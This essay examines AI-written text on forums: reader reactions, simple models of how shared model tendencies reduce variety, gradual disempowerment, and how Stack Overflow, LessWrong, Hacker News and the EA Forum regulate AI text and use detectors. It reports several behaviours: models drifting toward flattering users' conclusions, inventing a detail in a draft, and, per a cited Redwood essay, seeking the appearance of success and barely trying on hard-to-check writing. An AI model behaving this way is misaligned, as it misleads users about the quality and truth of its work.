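The same commenter said that nearly all PhD applications from non-native speakers now arrive in this style, so readers learn nothing from it, and a letter in good human prose stands out. Another added that native speakers are better at getting a model to sound human. If so, a reader who skips whatever sounds like AI will skip more second-language writers than native speakers, even if both groups use AI equally.

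### When readers learn that Claude drafted a post

One LessWrong author, a researcher, disclosed after publishing a post that Claude Opus 4.1 had written much of it. He had given Claude a detailed outline, an older draft with a different structure and a sample of his style. After several rounds of changes with Claude, he edited the text substantially himself. He was shocked by how good Claude had been.

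One reader objected that there was no way to opt out of this prank. The researcher answered that he hadn't meant it as a prank and had only wanted to write faster and better. When he asked for more detail, a reader said that AI text might make them a worse writer, or harm their thinking, without their noticing. The reader added that they would probably leave the site if people kept posting AI text without a warning at the top.

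Even if the post was good, the worry about its effect on the reader's own writing would still apply, though one post is unlikely to do much damage. The stronger complaint is that readers didn't get to choose whether to read AI-generated writing. A vegetarian who enjoys a soup and then learns that it contained meat stock can still object, however good it tasted. The comparison works only if the author had reason to know what readers wanted, and on LessWrong in 2025 people still disagreed about what they could expect. A label would have let readers choose, but it might have put off some who would have liked the post.

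Another reader, who usually liked the researcher's work, realized they had downvoted the post and now thought the AI writing was clearly why. The researcher thought the post's argument was less well structured than usual and said this was his own fault. The reader found the prose too polished, like an essay written for a grade, and missed the usual humour, but admitted that they might be reading too much into it by then. The downvote is better evidence than the explanation because it came before the disclosure.

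### The cost of checking

A reader who cares only about quality can still have a good reason to avoid AI text, because finding out whether a post is good takes time. Suppose a fraction $q$ of some kind of post is good, a good post is worth $V$ minutes of the reader's time, and reading any post takes $c$ minutes. The average gain from reading one is:

$$qV - c$$

Suppose a good post is worth an hour of the reader's time and every post takes 10 minutes to read. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than one in six posts is good. Suppose also that 25% of posts that sound human are good, but only 5% of posts that sound like AI are. (These numbers are made up.) Reading 100 posts that sound human gains the reader 500 minutes, while reading 100 that sound like AI loses 700. With these numbers, the reader does better to skip posts that sound like AI, even though this means missing five good ones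 in every 100.

Generating text takes very little effort, so people can post far more of it than others have time to check. Gwern therefore thinks that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. This rule would discourage people from leaving the checking to their readers.

The reasoning for filtering out AI-generated posts would also justify ignoring all newcomers, or anyone with poor spelling, if their posts were worse on average. A post's origin is useful for guessing its quality before reading it, but it gives no reason to reject a post that someone trustworthy has read and found good.

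Better models could weaken the filter in two ways. If 30% of posts that sound like AI were good, the reader in the example would gain by reading them. And if AI text stopped sounding like AI, readers could no longer apply the filter without labels or detectors.

Gwern's other point, that readers can ask a model themselves, gets stronger as models improve and more people use them. But it doesn't apply to readers who don't think to ask. A commenter under Mills's post asks an LLM to check sensational stories on Facebook, then replies to them with a short summary. Some people appreciate the summaries, although they could have asked a model themselves.

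### Whether authors can check their own AI text

The quality view usually relies on authors to check their own text, and they may not be good at it. On the EA Forum, one member said they wrote with an LLM but that the ideas were their own and they revised everything before posting. Another replied that people who do this underestimate, consistently, how obvious and off-putting it is to readers. A LessWrong moderator recalled a user who offered an AI-written comment as a decent example, then agreed after some pushback that it had less meaning than they'd thought.

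These are anecdotes, and the confirmation-bias objection applies to them too, since readers don't write to an author about AI text they didn't notice. Authors also misjudge prose they wrote without AI. But Stafiniak, who defends the practice, describes a problem more specific to AI. A capable model can assemble arguments and citations into a coherent case while drifting towards the conclusions the user seems to want. He says this affects people who think carefully before they prompt, and he doesn't claim to have solved it.

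Stafiniak's essay contains a small error by a model. According to the text, a friend challenged the authors after reading a draft. Stafiniak inserted a note saying that Claude had jumped to conclusions and that the friend hadn't seen the article. He knew the friend, so he caught a mistake that no reader could have caught.

Readers may even reward such additions. In the LinkedIn experiment, one prompt asked the model to insert an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated these posts 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness, on a 5-point scale, than posts from the plain "refine" prompt. The prompt also asked the model to fit the post to LinkedIn and make it more exciting, so the invented idea may not have caused the higher rating, but it didn't put readers off. A forum that judged quality by votes could have the same problem.

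Better models will probably invent fewer facts, which would make careless authors less dangerous, but they may not become less likely to drift into flattering their users. A more capable model could build a more convincing case for a user's mistaken idea, and the user would have less reason to doubt it.

### What a reader can't learn from the text alone

Readers sometimes want to know things that the text doesn't contain, such as what its author believes. Stafiniak admits that he leaves in some of Claude's arguments and examples because they are interesting, not because they are exactly what he would have written. A reader can assess those arguments without knowing whether he believes them, but assessing them won't reveal what he thinks, which the reader might want to know before deciding whether to work with him.

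He concedes in a postscript that this is a real drawback and that crediting Claude doesn't make up for it. He suggests marking the claims he would defend under pressure.

Better models don't remove this cost, but the quality view can allow for it by treating knowledge of what an author thinks as a separate good that matters only for some texts. One commenter under Mills's post lets Claude write technical specifications and research papers, which only have to convey decisions or results, but not blog essays or book chapters. Another agreed about specifications but objected that many research papers also convey their authors' ideas, and that Claude tends to overstate results.

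## Whether many individual delegations add up to misalignment

A forum could check every post for quality, accept only the good ones, and still become a worse place to read. Anyone who judges posts one at a time will miss a slight tilt that thousands of them share. The aggregate claim is about such a tilt, and the full argument has five steps:

1. Each writer gains by letting a model do some of the writing.
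2. The models share certain tendencies, in what they emphasize and conclude as well as in style.
3. The community's discussion therefore shifts towards those tendencies.
4. The members would not have chosen that shift.
5. No member can reverse it alone.

Few people state all five steps. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* explains the middle ones clearly under the heading "Correlated Communication". It starts from *anchoring*, the finding that people who hear someone else's estimate before making their own tend to stay too close to it. One explanation is that they start from the number they heard and adjust it only until it seems plausible. The essay argues that writers treat a model's draft the same way. Someone writing alone looks for the words that best fit the idea, while someone reading a draft may approve whatever is close enough, even if it hedges in different places than they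 would have. If many people approve drafts from the same few models, their small departures from what they meant will tend to be in the same direction, though the essay doesn't call this misalignment.

LessWrong's rules on AI writing don't depend on this argument either. They rest mainly on testimony, which would matter even if every member used a different model.

### A toy model of a shared tilt

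Suppose writer $i$ holds a position $x_i$ that we can place on a scale, and the model's usual answer is $m$. The writer publishes a mix of the two, with weight $w$ on the model:

$$y_i = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,m$$

The average published position and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) are then:

$$\bar{y} = \bar{x} + w(m - \bar{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

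If each writer gives the model's position a weight of $w$ and their own a weight of $1 - w$, the writers' average position moves towards the model's by $w$ times the gap between them. When $w$ is 0.3, the distance between any two writers shrinks by 30%. Because variance squares distances, only 49% of it remains, which makes the loss look dramatic.

Every post can improve while the group does worse. Suppose four programmers estimate what share of a website's crashes comes from the retry loop. The true figure is 50%, and the model they all consult gives 60%. Each programmer weights that answer at 0.3.

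| | Own estimate | Published estimate | Error without the model | Error with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 32% | 30 points | 18 points |
| Ben | 30% | 39% | 20 | 11 |
| Chloe | 70% | 67% | 20 | 17 |
| Dev | 80% | 74% | 30 | 24 |
| Average of the four estimates | 50% | 53% | 0 | 3 |

All four programmers get closer to the truth, but their average, which was exactly right, is now 3 points too high. Their original errors cancelled out, whereas the model moved them all towards the same wrong answer. Someone who reads only one post is better off, since the typical error falls from 25 points to 17.5, but someone who averages the whole thread is slightly worse off.

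I chose numbers that make the human average exactly right. If all four had guessed too low, the model would have improved the average as well. Whether a fall in variety does harm therefore depends on whether the group benefited from the differences between people.

The example also shows why votes are poor evidence for step 4. Each of the four published estimates deserves more upvotes than the one it replaced, so votes on single posts would show only improvement. A better test would be to show members whole threads from before and after the shift and ask which they prefer. This would still miss anyone who had already left because of the change.

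### Different models, and models that adapt

One might hope to restore variety by having people use different models. If each writer's model has its own position, unrelated to the writer's, the variance becomes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

With $w = 0.3$, the remaining variance would rise from 49% to only 58% even if the models differed from each other as much as the writers do, because mixing two unrelated positions tends to produce something closer to the middle. If the models had a tenth of the writers' variance, it would be about 50%. Since assistants from different companies sound so alike, persuading members to switch brands would probably add little variety. It might still reduce the error in the average, because different models' errors could cancel out.

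A model that adapts to its user does more. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* represents a writer's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often they use certain words or sentence structures. With one shared model and the same weight for everyone, the differences between writers shrink just as they do in the toy model. The paper then gives each writer a personal model that learns partly from that writer's published text and partly from everyone's. If a share $\rho$ of what it learns comes from its own user, the remaining variety is:

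$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{(1-\rho w)^2}$$

With $w = 0.3$ and $\rho = 2/3$, about 77% remains, and with $\rho = 1$ the loss eventually disappears. But the paper covers only linguistic features, and a model that preserves a person's style may still give everyone the same arguments.

The toy model also treats the weight as fixed, although people decide how much to rely on AI. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) lets users make that choice. The AI has accurate information about how preferences vary across the population, but each user has to make an effort to tell it what they want. People with typical tastes accept the default answer. Those with less typical tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves.

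People with moderately unusual tastes end up furthest from what they wanted, because the default doesn't suit them but their tastes aren't unusual enough to make working alone worth the effort. Variety falls even though the AI has no bias and every user makes a sensible choice. A slight political lean in the AI barely reduces users' satisfaction, but it still affects what they produce, even when they try to correct it.

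The problem can get worse when developers train the next model on this output. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* finds that if all writers give a shared model the same fixed weight, retraining it changes the style they converge on but doesn't bring them closer together. Castro and colleagues get a more worrying result because their users can change how much they rely on the AI. A model trained on less varied text takes more effort to steer towards an unusual taste, so more people settle for something ordinary, and the next model's training data becomes even less varied.

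If everyone has to use the AI and tastes lie within a limited range, output can keep growing more alike until it is all identical. If people can opt out, the users with the most unusual tastes eventually do so, and their work keeps some variety in the training data. In the paper's simulations, variety then falls and recovers in cycles.

### Why holding out doesn't help the person who does it

People who dislike the shift could write for themselves. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* treats that choice as a game in which a writer cares about three things: seeming clear and polished by matching the model's norm (with strength $b$), keeping to their own preferred style (with strength $c$), and being distinguishable from other writers (with strength $\theta$). How distinguishable a writer is depends on what everyone else does.

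In the simplest version, all writers have the same $b$, $c$ and $\theta$, and their stylistic quirks are unrelated to each other. If $b$ is greater than $\theta$, each writer does best by giving the model this weight:

$$w_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}$$

The weight that would be best for the writers as a group is lower:

$$w_{\text{best}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}, \qquad \text{or } 0 \text{ if } b \le 2\theta$$

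The second $\theta$ appears because one writer's distinctive style also makes other people's styles stand out, a benefit the writer ignores when deciding whether to delegate.

The table shows one writer's payoff from the paper's formula, in arbitrary units, when $b = 6$, $c = 7$ and $\theta = 3$. These made-up values give a chosen weight of 0.3, as in the toy model, and a best weight of 0.

| | Everyone else writes alone | Everyone else gives the model a weight of 0.3 |
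|---|---|---|
| This writer writes alone | 0 | −1.53 |
| This writer gives the model a weight of 0.3 | +0.90 | −0.63 |

A writer gains 0.90 by using the model, whatever the others do. But if everyone uses it, each writer ends up at −0.63, when they could all have had 0 by not using it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who holds out while everyone else uses the model does worst, because they give up the polish and still have less variety to enjoy.

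This is the best support for step 5, but it depends on $\theta$ being above zero. If writers don't value being distinct, the chosen weight and the best weight are the same, and the shift is just useful standardization. That could easily be true of bug reports. Readers who value variety but never post would add to the loss, because writers have no reason to consider them. The paper supports its mathematics with simulations, not forum data, so it shows that a trap is possible without showing that any forum is in one.

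Even if the argument holds, the shift may not be permanent. Individuals have difficulty escaping a prisoner's dilemma, but a group may escape it if its members can agree on a rule and enforce it.

### Gradual disempowerment and culture

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument on a much larger scale. They use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a process in which AI replaces human work in many small steps, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't run without them. As AI takes over more of the work, both kinds of influence may weaken. Their argument doesn't depend on any AI system deceiving anyone.

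Because people had to create culture and pass it on, ideas they couldn't live with were at a disadvantage, even if nobody set out to suppress them. AI-generated text can spread with less human involvement, especially if other AI systems recommend or summarize it. This change is hard to refuse because people who avoid AI may fall behind competitors who use it.

On a forum, members traditionally had to care about an argument enough to write it down, and others had to care enough to answer. If models draft the posts and the replies, an argument can circulate for weeks even if hardly anyone believes it. Most forums are still far from this, because people who delegate their writing still do much of the selection, by choosing what to publish and voting on what they read. The case that individual delegations add up to misalignment becomes stronger as people also delegate the reading and voting.

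Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's societal systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences, though they don't claim that these systems are just or satisfy everyone. Even this modest claim may be too generous. Television and social media have always depended on human audiences, yet some of their owners made money by keeping people angry. Before ChatGPT, forum users already voted for confident posts that turned out to be wrong. If human participation never kept culture very responsive to what people want, replacing it may do less damage than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But communities that were already bad at correcting themselves may be slow to notice a further decline.

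Another objection is that people resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening, organize and push back. Forum members and moderators already do this on a small scale when they complain about AI text or restrict it. This weakens any version of step 5 that treats the shift as irreversible.

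People's reactions can also speed up a decline. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, members who believe most of a forum's posts are AI-generated may stop writing carefully or leave. AI text would then make up a larger share of the posts, even if the original belief was false.

### A case from research writing

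The EA Forum post *ai should not be used for research writing tasks* lists gradual disempowerment among the harms its author has seen in other researchers. The author attended a meeting where academics were to brainstorm a grant proposal in AI safety. The lead researcher opened by presenting ten ideas from ChatGPT and told the group to start from those. By the end of the day, the document was almost the same as ChatGPT's first response. The author considered the ideas six years out of date and too focused on America for a European project, but the proposal won funding.

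The author says that similar things have happened several times since, and blames the decline of original proposals in the field on everyone reading the same AI output. This is close to the aggregate claim, and the funding matters because it rewards the behaviour. But the account comes from one dissatisfied participant, and it doesn't fit step 1 very well. Someone in charge decided to delegate, rather than each researcher at the meeting deciding that it would help them. People who suggested new ideas were told that the list was already settled, and a leader could have turned them away in the same way with a list of ten ideas of their own.

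One commenter recommended using AI more carefully instead of giving it up. They compared it to a calculator, which has probably made people worse at mental arithmetic but is still worth having, and said that AI helps them spot holes in an argument without waiting days for a colleague. The comparison is reasonable for the loss of skill, but it doesn't address the loss of variety. Calculators should all give the same answer because only one answer is right, whereas a funder that receives fifty proposals wants some variety among them.

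### Where the harm comes from

Whether "misalignment" is a good word for any of this depends on the cause. One test is to imagine replacing the models with human ghostwriters who are just as cheap and fast but each have different habits. If the forum would still be in trouble because nobody could keep up with the posts, the cause is volume. If the trouble would disappear, the cause is something the models share. And if members would stop posting unchecked text once it no longer earned them karma or helped their careers, users' incentives are at least part of the cause.

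The models may also share a flaw. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that training can teach models to seek the appearance of success. It adds that models seem to barely try on tasks that are hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing, probably for partly different reasons. These are one researcher's impressions of models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. If the impressions are right, many users are getting worse drafts than they think. That would be narrow misalignment repeated across many users, and step 1 would fail, because the writers would only seem to gain.

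Three familiar cases help to separate the other causes:

- **An overgrazed pasture.** The cows that ruin the grass don't need to have anything in common except an appetite, and nobody calls them misaligned. Readers' limited attention is a shared resource of this kind, so a flood of AI posts can exhaust it even if every model is different.
- **A change in fashion.** Nobody votes for a new slang word, and some members will hate it. But it spreads because people hear it and choose to use it, and it can disappear in the same way. A model's habits depend partly on decisions at one company, which can change thousands of people's posts within weeks. OpenAI's goblins spread like this.
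- **Spell-checking.** A spell-checker also pushes everyone towards a shared standard, and it removes far more variety in spelling than a model removes in opinions. Hardly anyone objects, because few people want variety in spelling. In the game above, this is the case where $\theta$ is zero.

The claim that many individual delegations add up to misalignment is most distinctive when the models share a tendency, the tendency does little harm in any one post, and community members value what it removes. Large numbers of careless posts are a real problem, but one closer to the overgrazing of a shared pasture.

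### The wide and the narrow use of the word

The case for calling many individual delegations misalignment is that a system can serve every user and still harm the group. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI which does what people intend can still reduce their ability to direct their own lives. *the frictionless double*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, has a similar argument in its comments, where the poster wrote that a system can be "aligned with every local feedback signal and still be globally corrosive". If a company trains a model to keep people using its product, the model may succeed perfectly while making its users worse off.

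Using "misalignment" in the wide sense also has a practical advantage. A developer who tests one answer at a time would approve all four estimates in the crash example. Calling the combined result a kind of misalignment gives developers a reason to test what happens when thousands of people use the same model, and only developers can change a tendency at its source.

The case against calling the combined effect misalignment is that the word would then cover almost any unwanted social change. Traffic jams and high rents also result from many people doing what suits them, and calling cars or houses misaligned would explain nothing. Narrow alignment has a fairly clear target, which is what developers and users intend, but a community has no single intention, and its members may disagree about whether the forum has become worse. Second-language writers who can finally take part might reasonably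 see the same shift as an improvement. In the exchange under *the frictionless double*, its author conceded that this isn't an alignment problem if alignment only means reliably pursuing the intended target.

I think the wide use of "misalignment" is defensible if people keep it for cases where the models' shared tendencies have effects that volume and incentives can't explain. They should also be able to say which community members object and to what. Without those limits, the word mostly adds alarm and can lead people to the wrong remedy.

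| Main cause of the harm | More precise description | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that training put into the models | Narrow misalignment | Developers correct the reward or the training data |
| Shared tendencies that do little harm in any one post | Aggregate misalignment | Developers make models adapt to each writer and preserve unusual views |
| Each writer gains by doing what hurts the group | A collective action problem | Communities adopt norms or rules that apply to everyone |
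| Too many careless posts | A problem of volume and quality | Moderators filter posts or limit how many people can submit |

Several causes can operate at once, and some remedies address more than one. A rule against AI text would reduce the volume of posts and their shared tilt, but it would remove the benefits to individual writers. A quality filter would not reduce the tilt, because each post may be better than the one its author would have written unaided, and so pass the filter.

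Making AI more accurate may not be enough either. In the model by Castro and colleagues, when everyone uses the AI, the population can be better off if developers train it to exaggerate slightly how common unusual tastes are, even though this makes it less accurate about people.

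## How communities adopt, copy and enforce rules on AI writing

Rules on AI writing usually begin as complaints. Moderators settle the first cases one at a time. Later, someone writes down a rule, explains the reason for it and has to find a way to enforce it. The order can vary. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, had a written rule within days.

### Stack Overflow's ban

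Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, five days after its release. The *Temporary policy* (2022) gives accuracy as the main reason. ChatGPT was right too rarely, so its answers harmed people who were looking for correct ones. The policy also cites volume, in a passage that Willison (2022) quoted on his blog the next day. People had posted thousands of answers that looked plausible, and finding the wrong ones often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject, so the volunteers couldn't keep up.

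Neither reason depends on who wrote the answer. A person who posted thousands of plausible wrong answers would have caused the same trouble, and an accurate enough model would have removed the first reason. The ban has nevertheless outlasted the early models, and it was still in force in July 2026, when Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) described an overwhelming consensus for it, judging by members' votes. The company lets each site in the network make its own rule. The site's help pages have also given reasons that would still apply if models improved, namely that people who ask there expect an answer that a human wrote and checked, and that they may have asked a model already.

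DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the company's own experiment with AI answers, on sites whose moderators agreed to take part. A model drafts an answer, which stays hidden until members have verified and edited it. This addresses the accuracy problem by checking answers before publication rather than after, but volunteers still have to do the checking.

The ban may have discouraged some newcomers. A supplementary analysis in *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, suggests that fewer people made a first contribution afterwards. But beginners could also take their questions to ChatGPT instead, so the ban may not explain the whole decline.

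### The dispute over detectors

On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-generated content and to stop treating detector results as evidence. It published a shortened version of these instructions the next day but did not publish the full text until July, during a moderators' strike.

Stack Exchange (2023) reported that when it ran detectors on posts from before ChatGPT, which people had presumably written themselves, they classified 32% (±6 points) as AI-generated. Counting a post as AI-generated if either of two detectors flagged it raised the error rate to about 50%, and requiring both to agree lowered it to about 12%. The company also cited research in which detectors misclassified roughly 45% to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers.

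Its suspension records seemed to fit. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict. The figure was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. One commenter replied that people in some countries may use ChatGPT more. The company's comparison can't rule this out, because it rests on the assumption that people use ChatGPT at the same rate everywhere.

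Under the new instructions, moderators could act only if an author admitted using AI or had pasted in something as obvious as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, and they weren't allowed to ask for an admission. Many moderators thought this effectively ended the ban, and a strike began on 5 June. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that by 9 June more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 official moderators. The company called this a "small number of moderators (22%)". A striker replied that the signatories included most of the busiest moderation teams.

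Stack Overflow and its moderators disagreed about whether the moderators had relied on AI detectors. The moderators said that they had never used detectors as their main evidence, and that most of them hadn't used detectors at all. If that is true, the detectors' error rate shows little about how often moderators were wrong. The company had argued that people's instincts were suspect too, because faulty detectors had shaped their sense of what ChatGPT sounds like. A blind test could have shown how accurately the moderators recognized AI writing, and the company started to develop one.

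Negotiators announced an agreement on 2 August that allowed moderators to remove a post for one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. Moderators keep the list of signs private so that people can't learn to avoid those signs. Stack Exchange also agreed to show a warning when someone pastes text into the answer box, because many people whom moderators had warned or suspended hadn't known about the ban.

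### LessWrong's two policies

Stack Overflow's moderators could at least object that an answer was wrong, but errors in an essay are harder to prove. LessWrong's moderators first tried to regulate how much work went into a post.

*Policy for LLM writing on LessWrong*, published in March 2025, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. Established members could use a model if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. The policy suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, and told writers to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Moderators couldn't verify how long an author had spent on a post, so they had to judge it by its style.

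The style requirement amounted to a ban on most AI writing, but the moderators admit in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that they enforced it "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". They blame their moderation setup, in which admins review a newcomer's first submission before it appears but approved members' posts go live without review.

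The replacement, in March 2026, defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, however much a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. Light edits by a model, code and help with research don't count. Authors must put LLM output in a block that names the model, or in a labelled collapsible section. If the text outside the blocks scores too high on an automated detector, the site rejects the post, even from an approved member. The moderators also lowered the threshold for rejection.

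They kept the 2025 rules for AI agents. An agent may be a coauthor, but the main author must be a person with an existing account who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it. An agent may post without a human partner only if it has information few people know and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely.

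Commenters soon found unclear cases. The policy treats text as LLM output if its author "borrows language" from a model, and one commenter worried that picking up a single useful term from Claude would disqualify an essay they then wrote by hand. A moderator explained that the rule referred to whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write, and encouraged people to talk to models as much as they wanted.

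The design of the blocks caused a longer argument. A block has a small label at the top, a mark at the end and a different typeface in between, but several readers didn't notice the marking. One missed that Claude's contribution was in a block and almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule. Another reads the site through a feed reader, which doesn't show the marking. Gwern had tried a similar change of typeface for editorial notes on his own site and often failed to notice it himself.

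The moderator who defended the design wanted readers to be able to check where a passage came from without being constantly reminded of it. A more obtrusive block would discourage authors from labelling AI text and from using AI at all. Raemon, the moderator who had worried about AI text damaging the site's culture, would have made the blocks look like quotations, so that someone skimming couldn't mistake a model's words for the author's. He would also have told members, as a default, not to let models write for them. A label that warns readers more clearly also gives authors more reason to avoid it. One commenter was happy for the blocks to stay subtle, because authors would then use them freely and readers would know which authors to ignore.

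Neel Nanda objected that the policy lumped together many kinds of help. As he read it, he would have had to label several of his popular dictated posts, and he said he would have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. He suggested a tag that let authors choose from a range of levels. A moderator replied that a "50% AI written" label does almost nothing to preserve testimony, because a model may have made up some of the experiences in the post.

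The moderators did not object to Nanda's posts, which the site's detector had scored at zero, but he asked for clearer wording because the definition still seemed to include what he did.

The written rule is about how someone produced a text, but a detector can only examine the result. It will pass text that relies heavily on a model if the writer removes every trace of the model's style, and it may flag a person who naturally writes like a chatbot. The arrangement is hardest on conscientious authors, who label text that would have passed without a label. A moderator offered to review doubtful posts before publication and give authors permission to skip the block. In August 2026, the page with the 2025 policy still directed readers to the March rules.

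### Hacker News and the unwritten rule

Hacker News went years without a written rule on AI writing. In 2025, dang, one of its two moderators, said the site had never allowed generated comments and linked to statements he had made in 2020 and 2022. He was reluctant to add the ban to the guidelines because the technology was changing fast and members were handling the problem well.

In December 2025, embedding-shape asked in *Ask HN* whether the guidelines should forbid replies that only report what a chatbot said, in a post that received 962 points. embedding-shape thought it was unwelcoming that people could learn of the rule only by breaking it or seeing someone else break it. A long-time member answered that the site works like a common-law system, with the guidelines as a constitution and the moderators' comments as precedents. A complete list of rules, the member argued, would be too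 long for anyone to read, and people would argue about the exact wording. Others thought downvotes were enough.

By March 2026, the Hacker News guidelines included a rule against generated and AI-edited comments. According to the moderator dang, the rule covers editing to protect people who use ChatGPT to fix their grammar and don't realize how badly others will react. He had seen many of them receive angry replies, and he was particularly concerned about people who worry about their English.

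This is an unusual reason, since most such rules protect readers from writers. The rule may also be partly self-defeating, because it gives hostile readers something to cite and takes a tool away from the people who most want help with their English. One member objected that it is hard to tell what counts as editing, since even asking a model for a synonym might. LessWrong's moderators responded to such cases with definitions, while dang prefers to keep the rule vague and apply it with care.

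Enforcement depends on guesswork. In mid-2026, Hacker News moderator dang told a user whose posts the site had classified as AI-generated that there was no way to be sure they were. He said the site still had to use imperfect measures because it was "getting inundated" and members felt strongly about the issue. He added that in most of the similar cases he had traced, the person had used something like a grammar checker and hadn't thought of it as AI editing.

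The line in the guidelines covers comments but not the articles that members link to. In July 2026, levkk proposed in *Ask HN* a flag that would mark an article as AI-generated without lowering its rank, and the post received 1,102 points. dang replied in the thread that readers were developing an "allergy" to prose that sounds like a model and now treated it as low-status. He expected to start asking members why they had flagged a post, with AI generation as one of the options. When asked whether this would make AI-generated articles a breach of the rules, he said he didn't know yet but agreed that it would follow. Adding the option could therefore establish an unwritten rule against them.

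In the same thread, a participant wrote a long, friendly answer to a critic, then decided the critic's comment was "clearly ai-written" and regretted the effort. The critic denied it. Members have asked for a guideline against such accusations because the resulting arguments distract from the subject and nobody can settle them.

### The EA Forum's move from disclosure to labels

On 7 May 2026, the EA Forum's moderators began requiring authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) present this as a compromise. They argue that a ban would shut out writers who find models very helpful, while leaving everything to votes would waste readers' time on posts that look good but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

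Some members disliked the notice's position. One said that the first line of an essay should draw readers in. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a notice at the top implies that something is wrong with the post, so people might choose a way of working that doesn't require one, even if that makes the post worse. Tremlett replied that the notice was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome, and expected it to make few posts worse.

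The disclosure system lasted eight weeks. Some authors added notices when they hadn't used AI or had used it only for research. Others understated their use, opening low-effort generated posts with a statement that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. As a result, readers could learn more from a notice about how conscientious the author was than about how much AI text the post contained.

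Since 3 July, the EA Forum has scanned each post with the detector Pangram and labelled those that score high enough "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Comments and short posts called quick takes get no label, though the moderators would appreciate disclosure there. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. An author who disagrees with a label can contact them. The policy on the site was unchanged on 2 November (EA Forum, 2026).

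Authors can also see their label while a post is still a draft. This keeps honest authors from being surprised by the label after they publish, but it lets someone reword a generated post until the label disappears.

| Site | Main reason for the rule | What it covers | How moderators find AI text | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Wrong answers in large numbers | Generated content | A private list of signs | Removal and a warning, then suspensions |
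| LessWrong | Readers want the author's own testimony | Posts with AI text outside labelled blocks | A detector and their own judgement | Automatic rejection above a threshold |
| Hacker News | Conversation between humans | Generated or AI-edited comments | Imperfect measures and their own judgement | Case-by-case decisions |
| EA Forum | Readers should be able to choose | All posts | Pangram | A label, and less visibility for poor posts |

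### What detectors measure

Developers typically train a detector on examples of human and AI text. The detector gives each new text a score, and whoever uses it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. In a follow-up to the Stack Exchange test, on 500 answers from before ChatGPT, one detector wrongly flagged about 1 answer in 5.5 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 in 13 at 0.9.

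A detector's score measures how much a text resembles known AI writing. It doesn't show whether the author came up with the claims or checked them, and a detector can miss unfamiliar kinds of AI text. Pangram missed most of the base models' text in the study by Anand and colleagues, and nearly all of the fine-tuned model's text in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

An innocent author cares more about false alarms. The EA Forum's moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their own use, but neither their announcement nor LessWrong's includes an error rate. A critic of LessWrong's policy cited a 2025 test of another detector, GPTZero, in which long human essays got an average 14.75% chance of being AI-generated. That average doesn't show how many essays would be falsely flagged, because it could result from every essay scoring about 14.75%, with none near the threshold, or from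 about one in seven scoring 100% and the rest scoring 0.

Both forums could measure their detector's false alarm rate the way Stack Exchange did, by running it on posts from before ChatGPT. The measured rate might be too low if the detector's developers had trained it on the same posts.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong often

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much AI text there is to find. Let $p$ be the share of posts that are AI-written, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human posts it flags by mistake. Then

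$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}$$

When fewer posts are AI-written, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 human posts, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human posts, so about 35% of its flags are wrong.

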